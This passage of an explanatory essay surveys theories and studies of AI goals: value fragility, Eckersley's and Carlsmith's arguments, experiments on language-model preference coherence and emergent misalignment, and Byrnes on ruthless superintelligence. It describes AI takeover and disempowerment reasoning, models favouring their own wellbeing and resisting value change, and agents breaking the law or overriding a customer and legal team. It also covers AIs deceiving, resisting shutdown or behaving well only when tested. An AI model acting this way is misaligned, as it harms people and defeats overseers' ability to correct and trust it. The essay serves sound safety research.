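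Similar people can also want opposite things when they pursue their values to the extreme. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, while a negative utilitarian mainly wants to prevent suffering and might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Even classical utilitarians might disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is, and each camp might then regard the others' ideal universe as a waste.

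A defender of fragility could reply that people would agree if they thought long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans share genes and a basic brain design that AIs lack. But the argument from extremal Goodhart has no threshold for how large a difference in values must be, so we would need a further reason to think shared biology brings people close enough. Taken to the extreme, the argument would imply that you couldn't trust your own future self, because reading a book might change your values a little.

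Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people, given control of the future, would create a far better one than a future full of paperclips. But any reason for this optimism might apply to AIs too, which is a problem for the strict thesis. If selfish desires do little harm because people would eventually have enough for themselves, perhaps developers could give an AI goals that it could satisfy. If people's values are close enough because they grew up with similar stories and arguments, the values of an AI trained on the same material might be fairly close as well.

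So the strict thesis implies too much, but a narrower one still holds. An AI that optimises very hard and lacks a value on which the worth of other things depends would produce a future worth very little. Most people's values can still be good enough under this narrower thesis, since most people want someone to be there to enjoy the future.

Fragility would also affect how an AI regarded a future run by people. If slight differences in values made the AI's ideal future worthless to us, our ideal future would probably be worthless to the AI, so it would have little to lose by attempting a takeover. If values are less fragile, an AI with values roughly like ours might find a human-run world nearly as good as one it ran itself, and have less reason to risk a takeover.

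### Eckersley's two conjectures

An AI that recognised several conflicting values might also be less sure what to do, and Eckersley thought this would make it safer. He based his case on theorems about *population ethics*, the study of which populations are better than others. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be followed in four steps:

1. Begin with a small population of very happy people. Make them all a little happier and add a large number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
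2. Even out everyone's happiness at a low level. If enough people were added, the equal population seems at least as good as the unequal one.
3. Make everyone in the equal population slightly happier. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original population. A small, very happy population seems at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are all barely worth living.

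The steps form a circle, so no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley took this as evidence that an AI making important decisions should be uncertain about its objective, and he proved how much uncertainty is needed. If the AI can leave pairs of outcomes unranked, it must do so for at least two of the comparisons in the circle. It could instead give each comparison a probability. Every possible ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be 25 per cent or more. For a circle with *n* steps, this minimum is 1/*n*.

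He then proposed two conjectures but proved neither. The *totalitarian convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective, and always prefer more of it, will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. Other agents may well use their freedom to work against any very specific objective, so it can be rational to take that freedom away. Eckersley saw the same pattern in human politics, where totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty.

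The *pluralistic non-convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

Having several goals is different from being uncertain about one's goals. An AI could be certain that it wants paperclips and staples equally. The totalitarian conjecture applies to such an AI because it has no doubt about its goals.

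Uncertainty about its goal doesn't necessarily change what an AI does. Suppose an AI has one true goal and thinks it is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples. If it maximises expected value, it scores every outcome as half the number of paperclips plus half the number of staples. An AI that is certain it values both equally ranks every outcome the same way, so both AIs would clear a valley full of villagers to build factories.

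This looks like a counterexample to the pluralistic conjecture, but whether it is one depends on how broadly we read the exception for threats to a wide range of objectives. The villagers occupy land that the AI could use for paperclips, staples or almost anything else it might turn out to want. If occupying useful land doesn't count as such a threat, the conjecture is false. If it does count, this case doesn't refute the conjecture, but the conjecture then offers no protection to anyone who has something the AI could use.

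An AI that left outcomes unranked when its objectives conflicted, and rejected any action that set back one of them, would still clear the valley, because doing so gives it more paperclips and more staples. The villagers would be safe only if leaving them alone served one of its objectives better. If the AI saw even a 1 per cent chance that human welfare was the right goal, that would be enough to protect them, whereas an AI that maximised expected value might give that chance so little weight that it sacrificed them.

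Unlike plurality alone, uncertainty about what is valuable can give an AI a reason to ask people. Suppose each unit of resources will make either one paperclip or one staple, only one of which has any value, and only people know which. If the AI wiped people out before asking, it would have to guess, and could expect to achieve only half as much. But once it had the answer, it would no longer need them. People would be safe for longer if the AI always had more to learn from them, for instance because its goal was to give them what they wanted and their wishes kept changing.

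People's safety also depends on what an uncertain AI does when it can't decide. Eckersley lists options including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and doing research to break the tie. He also describes a rule under which the AI acts only if its best option leads the next by some margin of probability, and otherwise asks for supervision. An AI that asked would be much safer for people than one that chose at random, although both might be equally uncertain.

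The totalitarian conjecture has exceptions too. Just as a person can be certain that people should run their own lives, an AI might be certain that it wanted as many people as possible to do so. Its objective would be open-ended, but disempowering people would defeat it. Eckersley excluded objectives finely tuned to preserve all other agents, and doubted that anyone could define one properly. Still, the exception suggests that an AI's goals and its rule for acting on them matter more than its certainty about them.

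### A human value that would replace humans

An AI could also be dangerous if it were certain of a value that many people hold. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith argues that classical utilitarianism, pursued with enough power, would in theory lead to everyone's death. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness, so a utilitarian optimiser would produce more by using their atoms for *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

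Suppose a computer could produce as much happiness as a person while using one watt. Since a human body uses about 100 watts, the AI could run a hundred happy digital minds for each person it replaced. The AI would count the deaths as a loss, but the gain would be a hundred times as large and could continue for billions of years.

This AI values people's happiness for its own sake, so it isn't indifferent to them. But it is still willing to replace them, because it values the happiness and not the particular people who have it. A final goal that depends on how people fare is therefore not enough to make an AI safe for them.

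Valuing more things wouldn't by itself stop an AI from replacing people. Carlsmith asks whether it matters what an AI is trying to produce efficiently. An AI that valued happiness, friendship, beauty and knowledge could look for beings that had more of all four per watt than humans do. Its values would be plural, and it might have avoided every error in Yudkowsky's examples, but it would still replace us. Pluralism protects existing people only if one of the values is tied to them, such as loyalty to those already alive or respect for what they want.

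### Respect for boundaries

Carlsmith thinks a separate value, which he calls niceness, stops decent people from acting like this. Like the kindness that Christiano described, it involves caring about what other agents want. Carlsmith discusses an exchange in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society he disliked. Fridman could escape and take over, but he agreed that he wouldn't slaughter the aliens. Killing them would be wrong even if he could replace them with something he liked better.

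Carlsmith connects niceness with the liberal idea of boundaries, which give people control over their own bodies, homes and property. A person who respects boundaries may think that a neighbour wastes his evenings watching bad television and still leave him alone. Niceness doesn't mean adopting everyone else's goals. Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible, partly because that would include satisfying the preferences of sadists.

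In Carlsmith's main thought experiment, a group of people love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they fill their gardens and warehouses with boxes of paperclips. Most of us would see this as an odd hobby, not a danger. Carlsmith then supposes that the group becomes richer and more productive than everyone else, until it controls most of the future's resources without having cheated or hurt anybody. Other people keep large, secure territories where they can live as they like, and almost everything else becomes paperclips.

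Carlsmith would regard it as a catastrophic waste if paperclip lovers outcompeted people with better goals. But he distinguishes this from a future in which a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and takes what they had.

The example also shows that whether an agent respects people's boundaries is separate from whether its goals are good. A utilitarian optimiser has a goal that many people share, but it kills them because it doesn't respect their boundaries. Everyone survives the paperclip lovers, who respect boundaries despite having a pointless goal. An AI with many goals, none of them about human welfare, could therefore be fairly safe if it respected people's claims to their own lives and land.

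It matters whether respect is a limit on what the AI does or one more thing for it to promote. An AI whose goal was to minimise the number of boundary violations in the world might lock everyone up to stop people from violating each other's boundaries. An AI that simply refused to violate boundaries itself would not do this. It also wouldn't have to spend all its resources on removing the last trace of danger from people's lives, as an AI that ranked human safety above every other goal would. But designers would have to decide how much risk of an accidental violation was acceptable, because an AI that accepted none could hardly act.

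Another difficulty is deciding where the boundaries are. Carlsmith admits that the ethics of property raises many hard questions, such as whether wild animals own their territory and whether it would be right to tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers. For people facing a superintelligence, sunlight would be a more urgent case. An AI that never entered anyone's home could still freeze the Earth by surrounding the sun with collectors, and it might not consider this a violation if it thought nobody owned the sun. People would need boundaries that covered everything they depend on, and an AI that interpreted those boundaries as they did.

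### The utilitarian's reply

Utilitarians can answer that they have good reasons to respect boundaries even if only outcomes matter. People who calculate the benefits of breaking a rule often get the calculation wrong, especially when they stand to gain, so they may do more good by sticking to the rule even when breaking it seems better. Secure boundaries also save resources that people would otherwise spend on conflict, and free, tolerant societies attract talent. Carlsmith mentions that many European scientists, some of them German, worked on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis.

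These are good reasons for human utilitarians, who make mistakes and need other people's cooperation. They are much weaker for a superintelligence, which might calculate more reliably and have nothing to fear from anyone it harmed. Respect based on these reasons lasts only as long as the reasons apply, as is also true of care for people as a means.

A utilitarian could add that nobody should be certain enough about ethics to replace humanity with hedonium. Doing so would be irreversible, and if computers turned out not to be conscious, it would destroy everything of value. Eckersley would presumably agree. This is a strong reason to wait, but it would no longer apply to an AI that later settled its doubts about consciousness. Some utilitarians might then accept that replacement would be right. Others would revise their theory to count only the welfare of people who already exist, which would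 protect those people by giving up the idea that it doesn't matter whose happiness it is.

### What alignment researchers assume about value

Researchers who try to align AI with human values seldom say which theory of value they have in mind. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues analysed 94 papers on the subject in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They began with four influential papers on training AI from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. At least two team members read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

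| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Bases values on principles | 9% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% |
| Doesn't specify whose values the AI should follow | 91% |

Smart and colleagues conclude that the field is committed to seeing values as individual, unchanging and monist. The figures don't fully support the claim about monism. An AI can maximise a single number that combines several values, so a researcher who uses utility maximisation could still be a pluralist. The raters also agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper assumed monism or pluralism, compared with about 89 per cent on whether it treated values as measurable. Some of that disagreement may come from the question itself, but it would also be likely if most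 of the papers didn't take a clear position.

A clearer consequence of using preferences is that the system can't represent a rater being torn between two answers. In a typical set-up, a person or another AI picks the better of two answers, and the system learns a score that predicts these choices. Suppose a rater is torn between a frank answer and a kind one. Eckersley observed that existing systems treat this as either uncertainty about which is better or a judgment that the two are about equally good. If the system gives them equal scores, it must then rank a slightly clearer version of the frank answer above the kind one, even though the rater may be just as torn as before, like the person choosing between accounting and skydiving.

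## What is known about the goals of present AI systems

The AI systems that most people use are language models, which first learn to predict human-written text and then to give answers that earn rewards. When a model has to choose between two described outcomes, its answers usually fit a single ranking of outcomes fairly well. The ranking is much less consistent when researchers change the question, and it seems to have little effect on how well the model works. None of the main studies has found a language model that pursues one simple goal in every situation, as a paperclip maximiser would.

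### One ranking for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question offered two descriptions, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The team repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often the model preferred each one.

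They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers to fit the model's answers as closely as possible under the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here turns a gap in utility into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model picks each option half the time. If the gap is 1 and the two variances add up to 1, it picks *x* 84 per cent of the time. A close fit means that a single ranking, with some random noise, accounts for the answers.

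The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes formed a circle like the one in the valley example. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

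These results support the idea that large models have one ranking, but one ranking can reflect several goals. A model that valued animals, honesty and money could fit the formula perfectly if it weighed them consistently. A good fit therefore shows, at most, that a model combines its goals into one score.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to each model's choices, where *N* is the number of lives. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

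If these answers reveal real goals, GPT-4o values human lives but weighs them in a way that most people would reject. That would be closer to having an unwelcome goal about people than to being indifferent to them. Taken literally, the logarithmic curve implies that the model would not let any population fall to zero. But the curve only summarises answers to a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence of what the model would do if it controlled real resources.

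Larger models' rankings also showed a stronger preference against gaining power by force and against having their own values changed in future. Keeping one's present goals is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, although the team noted that its results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. Different models' rankings became more alike as the models got larger, perhaps because the models learn from overlapping text. If so, AIs from different companies could make the same mistake about people.

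### Does the ranking survive a closer test?

Forcing a model to choose between two options can create a preference it wouldn't otherwise show. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that answers in this format are highly sensitive to framing, and cites earlier work in which models moved from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to pick one of two options.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim about coherence by making outcomes better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle. After checks by people and another model, 100 ladders remained. The model being tested then chose between each step and each of 30 other outcomes,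 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against a given outcome if the model chose each step at least as often as any lower step.

They ran the test on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

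Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one, so coherence didn't simply grow with scale. The test is strict enough that a model would fail if it chose the fourth step 50 per cent of the time and the fifth 48 per cent, even if it got everything else in order. But the models were far from random, because if the seven rates were all different and came in random order, a ladder would pass only once in 5,040 tries.

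The test can also be too lenient, because a model that never chooses any step of a ladder passes. And it can misclassify a hard choice as an inconsistent one. Like the person choosing between accounting and skydiving, a model might still have no clear preference after a small improvement to A. Since it has to answer anyway, a tiny accidental dip in its preference for A could make it fail. Ajayi and colleagues made such dips less common by setting the models to give their most likely answer each time.

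### Several rankings in one model

A model might give inconsistent answers because it has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven models with publicly available weights. The models compared every pair within each of four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, American cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life).

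The team first asked whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. Under such a ranking, a model that picks A over B 80 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A rate of 60 per cent would break this rule without forming a circle, so a model can have few circles and still lack a single ranking. Nearly all the models broke the rule more often than chance allows, even when the team held the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

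Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. The mixture assumes that a model draws one ranking at random for each comparison and chooses by it, with some noise. They report an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads across the rankings.

| Who answered | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|
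| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| People | 2.57 | not tested |

The mixture of rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking, and it helped most with the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The most common ranking among people, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only the first kind of ranking.

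These models may have plural values, but patchy knowledge could produce the same statistics. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked cities by size, it put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which reflects confusion about Denver's size rather than plural values. The method also became less reliable in tests with five rankings, so the figures near 5 are the least certain.

If a model does have a mixture of rankings, an average of its answers can hide a serious risk. A model that gave people's lives great weight in 85 per cent of its decisions and none in the other 15 per cent would appear to care about people if its questionnaire answers were averaged. But if it made one irreversible decision, it would act on only one ranking, which could be the one that gives lives no weight. Such a mixture differs from what shard theory describes, in which a model's values depend on its situation,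 because the model can change rankings even when it faces the same question.

### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

A final goal should affect an agent's actions as well as its questionnaire answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted rankings of policies and of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality and animal species. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for checking.

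They then asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund some outcome. In one version of the prompt, that outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The researchers also tried prompts that might affect quality for other reasons.

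| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, so the models didn't do better work for the outcomes they had said they preferred. They were capable of better work, because a plea for effort improved it in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Most of the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives, so the models might have tried equally hard for both high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. But offering a high-ranked outcome didn't improve the work compared with offering nothing, which makes this explanation less likely.

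Models did worse work for a harmful cause, so some value seems to affect their conduct. It may be a broad one, such as avoiding harm, that a detailed ranking of nationalities doesn't capture. Rankings could also matter more when the task is to make a choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

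Many experiments that claim to study how AI models behave only study their answers to hypothetical questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for this, because its "revealed" choices were made in hypothetical cases that the models had no reason to think were real. It instead tests choices between real-world tasks, and cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

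*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) catalogued the values that Anthropic's models express in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. This method avoids the artificial choice between two options, but it can't separate final goals from instrumental ones. A model might express patience because it values patience, because patience helps the user, or because users reward patient answers. A model that expresses many values may therefore still have only a few final goals.

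### Narrow training can change conduct broadly

In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it misbehave on tasks unrelated to code. This is evidence that a model's good habits are not independent goals, since damaging one independent goal should leave the others intact.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect in Llama-3.3-70B with risky financial data. The training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered the model's score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty before the training. One version of this raised the honesty score to 79.4 per cent and cut the rate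 of misaligned answers to 24.2 per cent. The bad training evidently hadn't erased what the model had learned about honesty.

This supports the earlier worry about counting an AI's goals as separate chances for it to care about people. Many considerate habits offer little extra protection if a single round of bad training can shift what they all rest on. But most of the model's answers were still not misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found the damage broad but uneven across questions. They used the model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Narrow training seems to alter an existing mixture of tendencies instead of installing a new goal.

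### Are the errors systematic or erratic?

An AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common in more capable models. They split a model's error into *bias*, how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, how much its answers scatter:

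error = bias² + variance.

The team used *error-incoherence* to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

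The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

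Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

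A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias, can rise while its total error falls. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent while total error drops from 16 to 4. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless expect that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

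Critics objected that this conclusion goes beyond the experiments. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper slides between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. This seems right. An AI that wanted paperclips on every attempt might make a thousand on one and none on the next, so its results would have high variance even though its goal was stable.

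*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion, even if we accept the definition. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and fixes.

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly what they were measuring. They acknowledge this limit, which is the one that matters most for the argument about indifference. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate, because greater capability would reduce the other sources of error but not that one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about this case. The results are therefore mildly reassuring about accidental goals, but much less so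 about goals that developers specify badly. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

### Agents in a dilemma

Variance in test scores might matter less if models behaved consistently when people's interests were at stake. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, studied nine models acting as agents in three scripted dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for a legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial service wants a direct answer about data policy, but the agent has been told to send a link.

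The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording, and crossed them with five levels of stakes. They ran each combination 100 times. They didn't treat either option as correct in the main dilemmas, and asked only whether the model's choices had four features:

- *stability*: rewording doesn't change the choice
- *monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, the choice moves in one direction or stays put
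- *decisiveness*: the model doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin
- *Pareto viability*: when everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model takes it

No model had all four properties in all three dilemmas. In eight of the nine models, rewording alone could change how often the model made a given choice by more than 50 percentage points, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by as much as 99. Good performance in one dilemma didn't carry over to another. On a scale where 1 is best, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the dilemma about the chemical leak and 0.21 on the one about data.

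Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents, but their results suggest a narrower conclusion, that some models have firm dispositions about some matters and are erratic about others. Models usually responded to higher stakes in an orderly way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it added an insignificant fee, and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half the customer's pension. In a separate test of illegal insider trading, three of seven models refused at every level of randomness tested, while DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 per cent of runs at the lowest level and 53.3 per cent at a middling one. The study used only three scripted dilemmas, which is a small sample.

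An AI system can hold a value firmly and still apply it against the wishes of the person it is supposed to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so committed to openness about data that it kept disclosing details after the customer had asked to read the policy online instead and the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors.

The researchers offer two explanations for the instability, both of which fit the data. A model may have an underlying policy that surface wording obscures, in which case better training could bring it out. Or the model may have no underlying policy, in which case developers could get consistent behavior only by controlling the circumstances in which they use it.

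### What conduct can show about final goals

An AI's behavior can rule out some claims about its goals. For example, a model whose choices change completely when the same outcomes are reworded isn't following a fixed ranking of those outcomes. But behavior isn't enough to identify an AI's final goals, because an AI that is indifferent to people but needs their approval can be as helpful as one that cares about them.

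Suppose developers think it equally likely that an AI cares about people or is indifferent to them, and that an indifferent AI would betray them in 5 per cent of tests it thought nobody was monitoring. An indifferent AI would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 such tests, so a clean record would make the developers more than 99 per cent confident that the AI cared. If the AI recognised every test, it would have a clean record whether or not it cared, and the developers would learn nothing.

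A model's internal activity gives only limited evidence about its goals. Mazeika and colleagues could predict many of a model's preferences from this activity, and more accurately in larger models. But a model needs some idea of human welfare just to predict what people will write, so finding that idea inside it doesn't show that the model cares about human welfare.

### Carlsmith on strange but safe motives

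Even if present models have a messy mix of motives, those motives might be good enough. Carlsmith accepts that AIs may have strange, inhuman motives but argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that this need not be catastrophic. (He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic.) He compares such AIs to image classifiers, which can make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human but are reliable enough for many uses, including with pictures unlike those they learned from.

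His argument depends on what people ask the AI to do. He grants, for the sake of argument, that if an AI is going to shape the whole future by its own values, small errors in those values could be disastrous. But people could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses any chance to seize power. Its refusals would work like a person's unwillingness to steal, which doesn't require the right theory of the ideal society. Many different motives could produce the same refusal, so developers would have more room for error.

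He also thinks that training on human text makes human-like motives more likely. Natural selection couldn't give people the direct goal of spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept. Language models, however, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, before developers try to instil them. He argues that if we treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, we should also treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

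Present AIs sometimes deceive people or resist being shut down. Carlsmith thinks they mostly do so for understandable reasons, such as being helpful, playing a role or finishing a task, and he had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly alien goal. An agent that broke into a company's computers to learn how its own test was scored would also have an understandable motive, but that motive would protect outsiders no more than a desire to make paperclips would. Their safety depends less on whether the AI's goal is strange than on whether the AI treats harm to them as a reason to stop.

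Carlsmith would strengthen the AI's aversion to such actions. He admits that an AI with an ambitious goal might still find a harmful plan that its aversions don't quite rule out, and that strange motives make it harder to predict which plans those are. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AIs smarter than people, and hopes mainly that less capable AIs will be safe enough to help with alignment research.

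### Byrnes on ruthless superintelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless but denies that this is much evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. He expects a superintelligence to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody invents new techniques to prevent this.

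He starts from the fact that an AI that founded companies or created new sciences could not find the right actions by chance. He thinks only two explanations of how it finds them work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled people, which is where he believes language models get nearly all their abilities. Or it may want certain results and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls *consequentialism*. An AI that imitates people picks up some of their decency along with their skill, but one that searches for results has no such source of decency.

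Byrnes expects the search to turn harmless goals into dangerous ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" would become a drive to make sure the human is happy, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" would become "it's bad to get caught lying". This would happen to each goal separately, so giving an AI many goals wouldn't prevent it. People also pursue results, usually without being ruthless, but Byrnes credits this to evolved social instincts that nobody yet knows how to build into an AI. Christiano drew a more hopeful lesson from the human example.

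To explain why imitation isn't enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position went from the Stone Age to modern science without outside help. He thinks present language models couldn't do this. If a future version could, he argues, it would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on their results, and the effect of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

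A commenter replied that an AI that began by imitating people might become a consequentialist with human-like goals, and use those goals to guide what it learned next. People do this when they learn a trade without giving up their principles. The reply points to a weakness in Byrnes's case, because choosing ideas by their results doesn't settle which results count. A decent inventor also keeps the ideas that work, but she doesn't count an idea as working if it hurts people. Byrnes's worry is still reasonable if developers reward only results they can measure, since those measurements would often leave out harm to outsiders.

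Carlsmith expects safe behaviour to carry over from present models to somewhat more capable ones, as long as developers keep training them to follow instructions and refuse power. Byrnes expects consideration for people to disappear as AIs rely less on imitation and more on searching for actions that get results. Today's mostly well-behaved models fit both predictions. A better test would be an AI that had learned most of its skills from rewards for results, and that could gain something by making a stranger worse off, with good reason to think nobody would find out. If such AIs regularly declined to do so, Byrnes's prediction would look much weaker. If they declined only when a grader could see, Carlsmith would have less reason to trust the good behaviour of the models that came before them.
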